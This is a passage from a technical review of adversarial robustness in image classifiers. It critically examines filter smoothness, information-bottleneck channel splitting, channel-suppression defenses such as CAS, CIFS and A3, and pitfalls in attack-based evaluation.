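Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, measured the smoothness of filters in three ImageNet architectures by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. They trained the robust versions against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 3. Mean total variation fell from 110.2 in the standard AlexNet to 63.6 in the robust one, and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but rose from 18.4 to 20.0 in ResNet-50. Their summary that robust networks have smoother filters therefore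 holds for two of the three architectures. Total variation also depends on the scale of the weights, since halving every weight halves it without changing the filter's shape.

Chen and colleagues also added mild Gaussian noise to images and measured the smoothness of AlexNet's activation maps. The first-layer maps became noisier in the standard version but hardly changed in the adversarially trained one. This is good evidence that the adversarially trained network's early filters block random noise, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that isn't random.

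The largest comparison had a different result. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared the 3 × 3 filters of 71 public robust models, covering 13 architectures, with those of normally trained counterparts. Almost all the robust CIFAR models had many first-layer filters that add up the colour channels at a single pixel. Such a filter passes every frequency equally, so it isn't smooth in the relevant sense. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the filter and the ReLU after it together remove small perturbations. Plots of the activations showed perturbations disappearing from parts of the image.

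In the deepest layers, the normal networks' filters resembled a Gaussian blur, while the robust networks' filters were more varied. These filters act on feature maps instead of pixels, so their smoothness has no simple relation to image frequency. Robust and normal filters also differed less on harder datasets. Gavrikov and Keuper's measure of their divergence was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure excludes the first layer, whose filters are larger than 3 × 3, and the ImageNet models were smaller and less robust.

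Wang and colleagues tested whether smoothness causes robustness. Without retraining, they added to each first-layer weight the sum of its eight neighbours multiplied by a factor ρ. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after smoothing at ρ = 1, with PGD at ε = 0.03, or about 8/255:

| Network | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% → 63.1% | 0.3% → 8.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% → 63.8% | 40.3% → 33.7% |

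Smoothing the standard network's filters lowers its clean accuracy by 22.5 points, and its accuracy under attack is still below the 10% expected from guessing. Smoothing makes the adversarially trained network less robust at this attack budget. Robust networks may have smooth filters in some architectures, but smoothing the filters doesn't make a network robust.

### What the neurons detect

Chen and colleagues next used Network Dissection to find what each channel responds to. This method compares a channel's activation map with human-drawn outlines of about 1,400 concepts and labels the channel with the best match. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, and reduced object detectors by 20% and part detectors by 26%. AlexNet's channels also became slightly more specialized, matching an average of 22.4 concepts each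 instead of 26.1.

The extra texture detectors are surprising because the adversarially trained networks relied less on texture overall. Chen and colleagues tested both adversarially trained and standard networks on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 67% matched the shape after adversarial training, compared with 25% after standard training.

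They traced this to single channels by setting one channel at a time to zero and counting how many shape-based and texture-based decisions changed. In standard AlexNet, removing a texture detector changed nearly twice as many texture-based decisions as shape-based ones. In the adversarially trained version, removing one affected both about equally. A detector for stripes or spirals can help a network recognize a shape, so its label doesn't show whether the classifier uses it for shape or texture. These results don't show how easily an attacker could reverse the new detectors, and neither do the neuron visualizations by Engstrom and colleagues.

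## Splitting a layer with an information bottleneck

An information bottleneck compresses a network's input while keeping what predicts the label. For an image X, its label Y and the network's features Z, the goal is to

maximize I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

where I is mutual information, the quantity Zhu and colleagues used to score neurons. The first term rewards information about the label, the second penalizes information about the image, and β sets the balance. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes only about 3.3 bits, so an ideal bottleneck could discard almost everything else in the image.

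*Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2022) used this idea to divide the channels of a trained network into a robust and a non-robust set. The robust set reaches almost perfect accuracy, even on attacked images, but the method uses the correct label of each test image to choose the set.

### Finding how much noise each channel takes

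The method leaves the network's weights alone and handles one image at a time:

1. Run the image through the network and record the output Z of the last convolutional layer. For each channel, compute the natural variance σ_z², which is the variance of its values over positions in the image.
2. Add Gaussian noise to Z, with a separate standard deviation σ for each channel, and pass the result through the rest of the network.
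3. Adjust the values of σ over 200 gradient steps to minimize the objective below.
4. Set the threshold T to the largest natural variance of any channel. A channel is robust if σ² > T and non-robust otherwise.
5. To test one set, put the channels outside it to zero and pass on the rest.

The objective is

cross-entropy of the noisy prediction + β · ½ Σ [ σ_z²/σ² + ln(σ²/σ_z²) − 1 ]

with the sum running over channels. Cross-entropy keeps the prediction close to the correct label. The second part stands in for the information about the image. It is zero when a channel's noise variance equals its natural variance and grows in both directions. For a channel with natural variance 1, it is 0.32 when the noise variance is 4 and 0.81 when it is 0.25.

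Kim and colleagues reason that a channel is robust if the network still predicts the label with large noise in that channel. If the prediction survives only small noise, they expect an attack to change the channel by more than the prediction can tolerate.

### Accuracy with one set of channels

They tested networks adversarially trained at ε = 0.03 in ℓ∞. They chose the sets on each clean image and applied the same sets to the attacked version. The table gives results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack.

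| Data | Images | Whole layer | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 40.32% | 99.85% | 13.66% |
| SVHN | clean | 90.35% | 99.76% | 57.09% |
| SVHN | PGD | 48.92% | 97.91% | 32.18% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | clean | 33.98% | 83.11% | 7.50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 16.13% | 77.59% | 4.69% |

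A larger network, WRN-28-10, gave a similar pattern.

The non-robust set isn't clearly more fragile than the whole layer. On CIFAR-10, it keeps 59% of its clean accuracy under PGD, compared with 56% for the whole layer, but under CW it keeps 39%, compared with 51%.

In standard networks, by contrast, the non-robust set was more accurate than the robust one, and few channels counted as robust. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the standard network's reliance on non-robust features, and they used adversarially trained networks for their main experiments.

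### Why the robust set beats the whole layer

Removing channels from the Tiny-ImageNet network raises its clean accuracy from 34% to 83%. Accuracy can rise this way because the cross-entropy in the objective uses the image's correct label, so the label influences which channels are kept.

Suppose four channels contribute +2, +1, −1.5 and −2.5 to the score for "truck" over "frog". The total is −1, so the network predicts "frog". If the correct label is "truck" and the method keeps the two channels that favour it, the total becomes +3. If the correct label is "frog", keeping the other two gives −4. Both predictions are right only because the method uses the correct label to choose the channels, and a working classifier doesn't have that label. A fair test would use one fixed set of channels for all images, or choose the set from the network's own prediction.

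The objective also suggests that the method picks out channels that favour the correct label. A channel that has no effect on the prediction settles at its natural variance, where the information penalty is lowest. That variance can't exceed T, so the rule classifies the channel as non-robust, even though the network tolerates any amount of noise in it. A channel can settle above T only if extra noise in it lowers the loss on the correct label.

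A ReLU follows the last convolution, and noise before a ReLU raises its average output. If the clean value is 0, for example, noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives an average output of 0.8. This helps the prediction when a higher channel output raises the correct class's score. With a purely linear head, noise could never lower the average loss, and no channel would pass the threshold. The robust set may therefore consist largely of channels that favour the correct class on that image, which would explain the set's accuracy.

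### Random noise and worst-case changes

Even without the label problem, noise inside the network wouldn't measure sensitivity to changes in the image, because the method adds it after the units have computed their values. In the earlier example of a layer with equally weighted units x₁ and 10x₂, both units have the same statistics on clean data, so the bottleneck assigns them the same noise on average, although x₂ is ten times as fragile.

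Random noise also partly cancels across channels, while an attacker can coordinate the changes to each channel so that they add up. If a score is the sum of 512 channels, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each channel typically shifts it by about 2.3, while moving every channel by 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts it by about 51.

The split also depends on each channel's scale, because every channel is compared with the same threshold T. Suppose T is 4. A channel with natural variance 4 that settles at a noise variance of 5 counts as robust, while one with natural variance 0.04 that settles at 1 counts as non-robust, even though its noise variance is 25 times its natural variance. Rescaling a channel and compensating in the next layer could move it from one set to the other without changing any prediction.

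### Two sets from any distribution

A threshold divides the channels into two sets even if their noise levels are spread evenly rather than clustered in two groups. A histogram of σ²/T would show which is the case, but Kim and colleagues report only how many channels fall on each side of the threshold as β varies.

As β increased, the number of robust channels steadily fell. The accuracy of the robust set rose and then dropped, and in some networks the non-robust set became more accurate once β passed 5. This is expected from the objective, since a large β pulls every channel's noise back to its natural variance, below T. The steady decline shows no sign of a gap, but it is weak evidence for a continuous range because changing β also changes the noise levels.

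They also used these curves to choose β, choosing values between 0.3 and 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The clean separation in the table is therefore partly a result of tuning. The reversal in standard networks is hard to interpret because an unsuitable β can also produce a reversal in an adversarially trained network.

### Pictures of the two sets and an attack

Kim and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate each set. Images for the robust set usually resembled the correct class, and those for the non-robust set usually resembled the class that an attack would produce. When the input had been attacked, the image generated for the whole layer resembled the one for the non-robust set. They conclude that non-robust features have meaning that people can recognize, contrary to the description by Ilyas and colleagues.

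The pictures support a narrower conclusion. Engstrom and colleagues showed that single neurons in adversarially trained networks already produce recognizable patterns, and the optimization here also included constraints that favour natural-looking images. If the method removes channels that support the correct class, the remaining channels will tend to show the runner-up class, which is often the class an attack makes the network predict.

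The same explanation applies to another of their results. They recomputed the sets on images that PGD had successfully attacked. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the network predicted the attack's class 93% of the time from the non-robust set alone. The whole network already predicted that class on all of these images, so removing evidence for the correct class would rarely change the prediction.

They then built an attack on the split. It starts from the Carlini–Wagner attack and adds a reward for large loss gradients at the non-robust channels. As a control, they rewarded large gradients at the robust channels instead. These are the accuracies of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks:

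| Attack | VGG-16 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 40.3% | 45.5% |
| With larger gradients at robust channels | 35.9% | 28.9% |
| With larger gradients at non-robust channels | 27.4% | 17.1% |

Targeting the non-robust channels does more damage than targeting the robust ones, but both beat the original attack. On WRN-28-10, targeting the robust channels accounts for more than half of the gain. The two sets can also differ in size, and a sum of gradients over more channels is naturally larger. A random set with the same number of channels would be a better control.

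Kim and colleagues also report that the new attack beats AutoAttack, which left 42.0% and 49.8%. The comparison is unequal because AutoAttack was limited to the ℓ∞ budget, while the new attack used the ℓ2 settings of Carlini–Wagner. Their AutoAttack figure for VGG-16 is also higher than the 40.9% they report for FAB alone, although the standard version of AutoAttack includes FAB.

### Learning the separation during training

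Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, train a network to separate the features itself. A shared network turns each clean image and its PGD version into feature maps. Three small encoders then produce a robust vector, a non-robust vector and a "domain-specific" vector that records whether the image was attacked. Several losses define their roles:

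- The robust vectors for the clean and attacked image must point in the same direction, and both must give the correct class.
- The non-robust vector must give the correct class on the clean image and a wrong one on the attacked image. The training reverses the gradient for this encoder to push it towards the error.
- A discriminator tries to tell clean from attacked images. The domain-specific encoder learns to help it, and the other two learn to fool it.
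- A penalty discourages the three vectors from depending on one another, and a decoder must be able to rebuild the original features from all three.

At test time the classifier uses only the robust vector, whereas some other methods recalibrate the non-robust part and keep it. The encoder produces this vector without using the label, so the resulting accuracy is a real test of the classifier, unlike the figures for Kim and colleagues' robust set. The table compares the method on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, which penalizes differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. In the last row, the training attack used AutoAttack's scale-independent loss instead of cross-entropy.

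| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.19% | 45.57% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 83.50% | 52.80% | 52.70% |
| Three encoders | 83.52% | 57.97% | 53.64% |
| Three encoders, other training loss | 87.20% | 63.28% | 48.30% |

The method leads TRADES by 5.2 points under PGD but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. In the last row, PGD overestimates robustness by at least 15 points. Under AutoAttack, the method also leads TRADES on Tiny-ImageNet, with 20.64% against 12.57%, but trails another defense, LBGAT, on CIFAR-100, with 27.93% against 29.33%.

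Some of the gain may not come from the separation. The training attacks used a random ε between 8/255 and 12/255 instead of the usual 8/255, and matching clean and attacked features can help even without a non-robust encoder. Training the same network on the same attacks with only the robust encoder would show what the other two add.

Wang and colleagues also use the discriminator as a detector. It identified attacked images 99.86% of the time and never flagged a clean one. Sending the images it judged clean to a standard network raised accuracy on clean images to 96.20% and left accuracy under PGD at 57.88%. But an attacker who knows about the detector would try to fool both it and the standard network at once, and PGD reduces the standard network's accuracy to 0%. Wang and colleagues don't report such an attack.

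The method shows that a network can learn two vectors that respond differently to attacks. Its losses train the network to produce both kinds of feature from the start, so the results can't show that ordinary networks contain both.

### Bottleneck training under strong attacks

Other researchers use the bottleneck to train the whole network, hoping that compression will remove fragile features. In the variational information bottleneck (VIB), the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, samples a value from that distribution and passes it on. A penalty keeps the distributions close to a standard Gaussian. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) instead keeps them close to a Gaussian for the image's class.

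The basic goal doesn't favour robust features, because mutual information doesn't depend on a feature's scale. x₁ and x₂ therefore count as equally informative about the label.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) tested a case in which compression should improve robustness. The sign of one input always gives the label, and that input's magnitude ranges up to 10. The sign of a second input gives the right label 90% of the time, and that input's magnitude never exceeds 1. An ideal bottleneck would keep one bit, the sign of the first input. An attacker who can change each input by 1 could flip that sign on only 10% of examples. The trained VIB classifier also used the second input, so changing that input alone by 1 was an effective attack.

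Korshunova and colleagues also found that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck networks. On MNIST, VIB networks kept more than 10% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.5, which allows changes large enough to turn every image solid grey, so the attack had clearly missed effective changes within that limit. Adding random restarts to 40-step PGD at ε = 0.2 reduced accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, a combination of strong attacks reduced ordinary networks to 0% and the best CEB network to 15.8%, and results varied widely with the random starting weights. They considered the results inconclusive about whether bottlenecks help at all.

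Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, replaced the fixed Gaussian with the features of an adversarially trained teacher network. The new network learns to match the teacher's features and its class probabilities. They compared it with CEB and with HBaR, which uses a different measure of dependence in place of mutual information. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

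| Method | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CEB | 0% | 48.87% |
| HBaR | 0% | 49.77% |
| Distillation from a robust teacher | 25.49% | 52.11% |

Adversarial training alone reached 47.73%, and TRADES reached 49.58%, so CEB and HBaR added little. Distillation did better, but mostly because of the teacher's class probabilities. Accuracy was still 51.48% without feature matching, the part that corresponds to compression. It fell to 43.79% with class probabilities from a standard teacher.

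Researchers have since applied bottlenecks in other settings. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses one to filter non-robust features out of text classifiers. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) studies a discrete version for radio signals, and *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) extends distillation to two teachers.

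Measured robustness still depends heavily on the choice of attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested MID, a privacy defense that limits how much a network's features depend on its input. On a face-recognition task at ε = 0.031, a ResNet-152 with MID had 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack alone but 0% under the full AutoAttack.

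## Suppressing or recalibrating non-robust channels

The methods below can work as defenses because, unlike the information-bottleneck split by Kim, Lee and Ro, they don't need the correct label of each test image. They predict a likely class or learn a mask inside the network, then weaken or repair some channels before the final classification. In tests with PGD, they appeared to make adversarially trained networks up to ten percentage points more robust. Stronger attacks removed most of these gains and turned two of them into losses.

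### Channels that attacks switch on

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared the penultimate layers of a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each class, they sorted the 512 channels by their weight in the head and plotted each channel's average activation on clean and attacked images. In the standard network, clean images mainly activated channels with positive weights for their class, while attacked images of the same class mainly activated channels with negative weights, which lower that class's score.

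Adversarial training brought the two patterns closer together, but about 150 negatively weighted channels were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones. This suggested that suppressing them might help.

Some of this pattern follows from how the head works. An attack can lower a class score only by reducing positively weighted channels or raising negatively weighted ones. If a channel with weight −0.4 for "truck" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the truck score falls by 0.2. The extra activity shows that the attack worked, but not that these channels are unusually fragile.

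The sign of a channel's weight also depends on the class. A channel with a negative weight for "truck" may have a positive one for "frog", so it can be suspect on one image and helpful on another. A negative weight alone therefore doesn't make a channel non-robust.

Yan and colleagues also found that, under 20 steps of PGD, the adversarially trained network kept 69.0% accuracy on automobiles but only 16.7% on cats. The most active channels tended to have the largest weights for automobiles, but ranked between 26th and 125th by weight for cats. The researchers therefore also tried making each channel's activation follow its relevance to the prediction.

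### Suppression with an auxiliary classifier

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) introduced Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS). It adds a small auxiliary classifier to an intermediate layer, which predicts the class from each channel's average activation. The network multiplies each channel by the auxiliary classifier's weight for one class. During training this is the correct class, and at test time it is the class the auxiliary classifier predicts. The training loss on attacked images is

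cross-entropy of the final prediction + β · average cross-entropy of the auxiliary predictions

where β sets how much the auxiliary predictions count.

Yan and colleagues use the same loss, up to a constant factor, for their own method, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS). It works as follows:

1. A small probe network predicts class scores from the layer's activations.
2. The method selects the two classes with the highest scores. During training, the correct class replaces the top one.
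3. A channel's relevance is the gradient of the sum of these two scores with respect to a uniform shift in the channel.
4. A fixed function turns relevance into a multiplier that is never negative, and the network multiplies the channel by it.

They select two classes because the top prediction is often wrong under attack. Under a 20-step PGD attack, an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 46.6% accuracy, but the correct class was among its top two predictions on 71.7% of images.

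They compared several functions for the last step. A steep sigmoid, which almost switches off channels with negative relevance, raised accuracy under this attack from 46.6% to 49.9%. A softmax, which also favours channels with higher relevance, raised it to 51.2% overall and from 16.7% to 22.3% on cats. With the softmax, the trained network relied on a few channels and gave most of the others weights close to zero.

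In the last block of the network the probe is linear, so a channel's relevance is the sum of its weights for the two selected classes. If these classes are "cat" and "dog", a channel with weights 0.5 and 0.5 has a relevance of 1, while one with weights 1 and −1 has a relevance of 0. The softmax then gives the first channel 2.7 times the multiplier of the second, although only the second helps to tell a cat from a dog.

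A linear probe also allows only 45 different masks, one for each pair of the ten classes. The image determines which pair applies, but the score does not measure how far an attacker could move a channel. Singh and colleagues' projection of the head had the same limitation.

### Repairing and rescaling

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argued in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* that suppression discards useful information. Their method, FSR, uses a learned mask to split a layer's activations into robust and non-robust parts, adjusts the non-robust part with a small additional network, and adds the two parts back together.

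FSR adds two terms to the adversarial training loss. The first trains the robust part to predict the correct class and the non-robust part to predict the most likely wrong class. The second trains the non-robust part, after adjustment, to predict the correct class. FTA2C (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this method by aligning the features of clean and attacked images more closely.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, replaced the repair network with a simple rescaling. Their module, A3, multiplies the vector of average channel activations by a learned matrix to get one number u for each channel. The channel's mask value is

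m = sigmoid( (u + random noise) / 0.1 )

which is usually close to 0 or 1. Let s₁ be the total size of all the activations and s₂ the total for the channels the mask marks. The module computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

and multiplies marked channels by 1 − f and unmarked ones by f.

For example, if s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, then f is 0.67, and the module multiplies marked channels by 0.33 and the rest by 0.67. Because of the logarithms, f exceeds one half for this s₁ whenever the marked channels hold more than about 3% of the total activation, so the module usually weakens marked channels more than the rest.

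Reversing the sign of the scaling gives an amplified version, which multiplies marked channels by 1.67 and the others by 1.33. Gonçalves and colleagues use this version only in training, where they add two terms to the usual adversarial loss:

- A ranking term penalizes the network if an attacked image with attenuated activations has a higher cross-entropy than the clean image with amplified activations.
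- A contrastive term makes the attenuated class scores for the clean and attacked images similar to each other and different from the amplified scores.

At test time the network uses only the attenuated activations.

### Comparison on the same baseline

Gonçalves and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods, using their official code and recommended settings. These are the accuracies for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞:

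| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 50.20% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 49.06% | 43.65% |
| With FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 49.24% | 45.92% |
| With FTA2C | 82.35% | 52.03% | 48.70% | 45.42% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

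Every method beats the baseline under PGD, but CAS and CIFS fall below it under AutoAttack. A3's gain shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.0.

The reversal for CAS and CIFS is consistent. Gonçalves and colleagues tested two architectures on three datasets with three kinds of adversarial training, making 18 comparisons. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS scored below the baseline in all 18. FSR scored above the baseline in 14, but its average gain was only 0.2 points. A3 scored above it in all 18, with gains of 0.9 to 4.3 points and an average of 2.3.

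AutoAttack might still overestimate robustness. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested nearly 50 defenses with a method that learns from its successful attacks where to start the next ones. The method lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack on every defense, but by only 0.1 points on average, whereas the accuracies originally reported for some defenses were more than 20 points too high.

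This suggests that AutoAttack's figures are usually close to the best that general-purpose attacks can achieve. But AutoAttack has no term for a mask or an auxiliary classifier, and the main comparison by Liu and colleagues includes none of these channel defenses, so FSR and A3 could lose more accuracy under an attack designed for them.

### Attacking the auxiliary classifier

Yan and colleagues ran such an attack on CAS and CIFS. They used the training loss as the attack's objective but let the attacker choose β. At β = 0, the attack targets only the final prediction, and as β grows, it targets the auxiliary predictions more. The table shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The accuracy without either module was 46.62%.

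| What the attack targets | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final prediction only (β = 0) | 88.45% | 52.64% |
| Both, β = 0.1 | 61.36% | 51.40% |
| Both, β = 2 | 49.76% | 51.23% |
| Both, β = 100 | 47.04% | 51.41% |
| Auxiliary classifier of the first module only | 45.29% | 54.96% |

CAS scored 86.73% on clean images, so the attack on its final prediction made the network slightly more accurate. This shows that the attack was following a misleading gradient. A likely reason is that CAS chooses its channel weights according to the auxiliary classifier's top class. That choice stays the same until the top class changes, so the gradient of the final loss gives the attack no direction for changing it. An attack on the auxiliary classifier changes the choice of weights directly.

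The original evaluation of CAS included the auxiliary classifier in the attack, but with the same β as in training. With β = 2, the value Yan and colleagues used to train CIFS, CAS appears 3.1 points more robust than the baseline, but under the strongest attack it is 1.3 points less robust.

CIFS resisted this test better. Its lowest accuracy over all values of β was 51.23% with 20 steps and 48.70% with 100 steps, compared with 46.62% and 44.72% for the baseline. These figures still favour the defense slightly, because Yan and colleagues chose the single most damaging β for the whole test set, and choosing it separately for each image could only lower the accuracy.

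Other results in the same paper weaken the case for CIFS. Adversarially trained networks often overfit, so their robust accuracy peaks partway through training and then falls. CIFS reduced this decline, and most of its gain disappears if each network is tested at its best epoch:

| Network | Epoch | Without CIFS | With CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | last | 44.72% | 48.70% |
| ResNet-18 | best | 49.47% | 49.76% |
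| WRN-28-10 | last | 47.08% | 51.51% |
| WRN-28-10 | best | 54.17% | 52.03% |

These accuracies are for 100 steps of PGD. At the best epoch, CIFS raised accuracy by 0.3 points on the smaller network and lowered it by 2.1 points on the larger one. Stopping training early would therefore help at least as much as CIFS. With TRADES in place of ordinary adversarial training, CIFS lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%.

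Yan and colleagues also reported a gain under AutoAttack, from 44.0% to 46.2%, whereas Gonçalves and colleagues later found a loss. Yan and colleagues tested only 2,000 images, with a version of AutoAttack that left out FAB and one of the two forms of PGD. The missing attacks may not explain the whole difference, because Gonçalves and colleagues also retrained the network, and theirs reached a lower clean accuracy.

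### Imbalanced gradients

PGD can overestimate robustness even when the gradient is neither zero nor random. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, identified a cause that depends on how the attack combines its goals. Many attacks try to increase the margin loss,

z_wrong − z_correct

where z_wrong is the highest score of any wrong class. An attack can increase this loss by raising the wrong score or lowering the correct one. If the two goals require opposite changes to the image, the attack follows whichever gradient is larger, even if the other direction would succeed.

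Ma and colleagues illustrate this with an input consisting of one number, 0, which the attacker can change to any value between −2 and 2. At first, increasing the number lowers the correct class's score quickly and the wrong class's score slowly. This raises the margin loss, so the attack moves to 2, where the classification is still correct. Moving towards −2 lowers the margin loss at first but leads to an adversarial example.

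Their Margin Decomposition attack avoids this by using only one of the two scores for its first 20 steps and the full margin loss for the remaining 80. It alternates between the two scores from one restart to the next. A defense called adversarial interpolation had 73.1% accuracy under PGD, 45.1% under the new attack, and 36.5% under AutoAttack.

One common cause is label smoothing, which trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class. Ma and colleagues added it to ordinary adversarial training of a WideResNet:

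| Training | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| With label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appears to add 5.8 points under PGD, more than CIFS did, but the stronger attack shows no improvement at all.

The usual checks for misleading gradients don't detect imbalanced gradients. Ma and colleagues applied them to four defenses with highly imbalanced gradients. As one would expect of a sound defense, PGD beat a single-step attack, attacks with an unlimited budget always succeeded, black-box attacks did less damage than PGD, and random sampling found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Using 100 restarts of 400 steps also left the measured accuracy far too high. Gonçalves and colleagues rely on similar checks to argue that A3 doesn't mislead attacks, so their results don't rule out imbalanced gradients in A3.

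Ma and colleagues didn't test any of the channel defenses, but the attacks on CAS show a similar effect. Attacking both auxiliary classifiers together was weaker than attacking only the first, leaving 47.06% accuracy instead of 45.29%. The same thing may have happened with CIFS, since the reduced AutoAttack omitted FAB, which Ma and colleagues found to be fairly effective against imbalanced gradients.

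A3's mask seems to make PGD less reliable. When Gonçalves and colleagues trained the module with a hard on-off mask instead of the smooth, noisy one, accuracy fell from 58.66% to 52.23% under 20-step PGD, but only from 47.28% to 46.83% under AutoAttack. Most of the smooth mask's apparent advantage therefore comes from images on which PGD missed an adversarial example. Running Margin Decomposition on A3 would show whether imbalanced gradients are the reason. If the noise stays on at test time, the attack should also average the gradient over many random draws of the noise.

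### What the remaining gain shows about the channels

A3 has the largest gain under AutoAttack, and Gonçalves and colleagues tested how much of it depends on the mask. They took the trained ResNet-18 and changed only what the module does at test time, attacking each version separately:

| Network and test-time setting | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 85.04% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
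| Trained with A3, attenuating | 84.37% | 57.01% | 47.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11% | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, amplifying | 84.16% | 47.81% | 45.92% |
| Trained with A3, marked channels removed | 85.04% | 48.27% | 46.55% |

With the module off, the network keeps 2.4 of the 3.0 points it gained under AutoAttack. Attenuating the channels adds only the other 0.6, although it appears to add 8.1 under PGD. Even the amplified version, which strengthens the marked channels most, is 1.6 points better than the baseline. Most of the gain therefore comes from what the network learned during training rather than from rescaling the channels at test time.

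Removing the marked channels hardly changes clean or robust accuracy. If they held useful, non-robust features that caused much of the vulnerability, removing them should lower clean accuracy and raise accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowers the network's accuracy by about 38 points when the module is off, and removing the marked channels recovers none of that loss. The marked channels alone give 32.4% accuracy on clean images, so they carry some information about the class, but the other channels evidently make it redundant.

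Gonçalves and colleagues also plotted the average activation size. In the network trained with A3, attacked images produced an extra peak at low values, which they interpret as a separate group of activations caused by the attack. The network trained without A3 had no such peak. As with the three-encoder network, the training encouraged a split, so the grouping isn't evidence that ordinary networks contain two kinds of channel.

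A gain of one to three points is also small compared with the effects of other training choices. Among the WideResNets that Ma and colleagues tested, ordinary adversarial training reached 44.5% under AutoAttack, and a version with early stopping reached 52.3%. These two networks may differ in other ways. However, the results for CIFS show that the choice of epoch alone can hide or reverse a gain of one to three points. The modules also make the network larger. A ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, to which A3 adds about 0.3 million, FSR about 1.3 million and FTA2C about 10.7 million.

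To test a channel score directly, researchers could train the same network with the mask values shuffled among the channels, keeping the extra parameters, the added losses and the overall amount of scaling the same. If the shuffled version were less robust at its best epoch, the difference would measure how much the scores contribute. The gain would not be evidence of which channels are fragile if both versions were equally robust. Researchers would still need to attack each selected channel to show whether it is non-robust.

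## What a linear classifier can do with frozen features

When researchers train a channel mask together with the rest of a network, any gain in robustness may come from the mask or from the rest of the network. Freezing the network and training only a new head removes this ambiguity, because the features stay the same and only the head's weights on them change. Singh and colleagues also changed only the head, but they projected its existing weights without retraining them.

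### Two objectives for the head

Let φ(x) be the penultimate vector and W the weights of the new head. Ordinary training of the head, known as linear probing, solves

minimize over W: E[ L(Wφ(x), y) ]

Adversarial linear probing solves

minimize over W: E[ max over δ of L(Wφ(x + δ), y) ]

The attacker changes the image, so the perturbation has to pass through the frozen layers.

The inputs x₁ and x₂ from the earlier worked example can stand in for frozen features. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the accuracies are:

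| Frozen features | What the head reads | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ + 10x₂, the best weights for clean data | 92% | 2% |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ only | 84% | 69% |
| x₂ only | x₂ | 84% | 0% |

If an ordinarily trained head resists attack, the weights that best predict the clean labels already tend to form robust combinations of features. If only an adversarially trained head resists attack, as in the first two rows, the layer contains a robust weighted sum of features that ordinary training does not find.

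If both heads fail, we know only that training didn't find a robust linear classifier on the layer's features. A nonlinear classifier might still be robust. Under attack, a feature can also stay positively correlated with the label but predict it too weakly to support an accurate classifier. A robust head doesn't show that the individual units are robust either, since many non-robust units can add up to a robust output.

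### Ordinary heads

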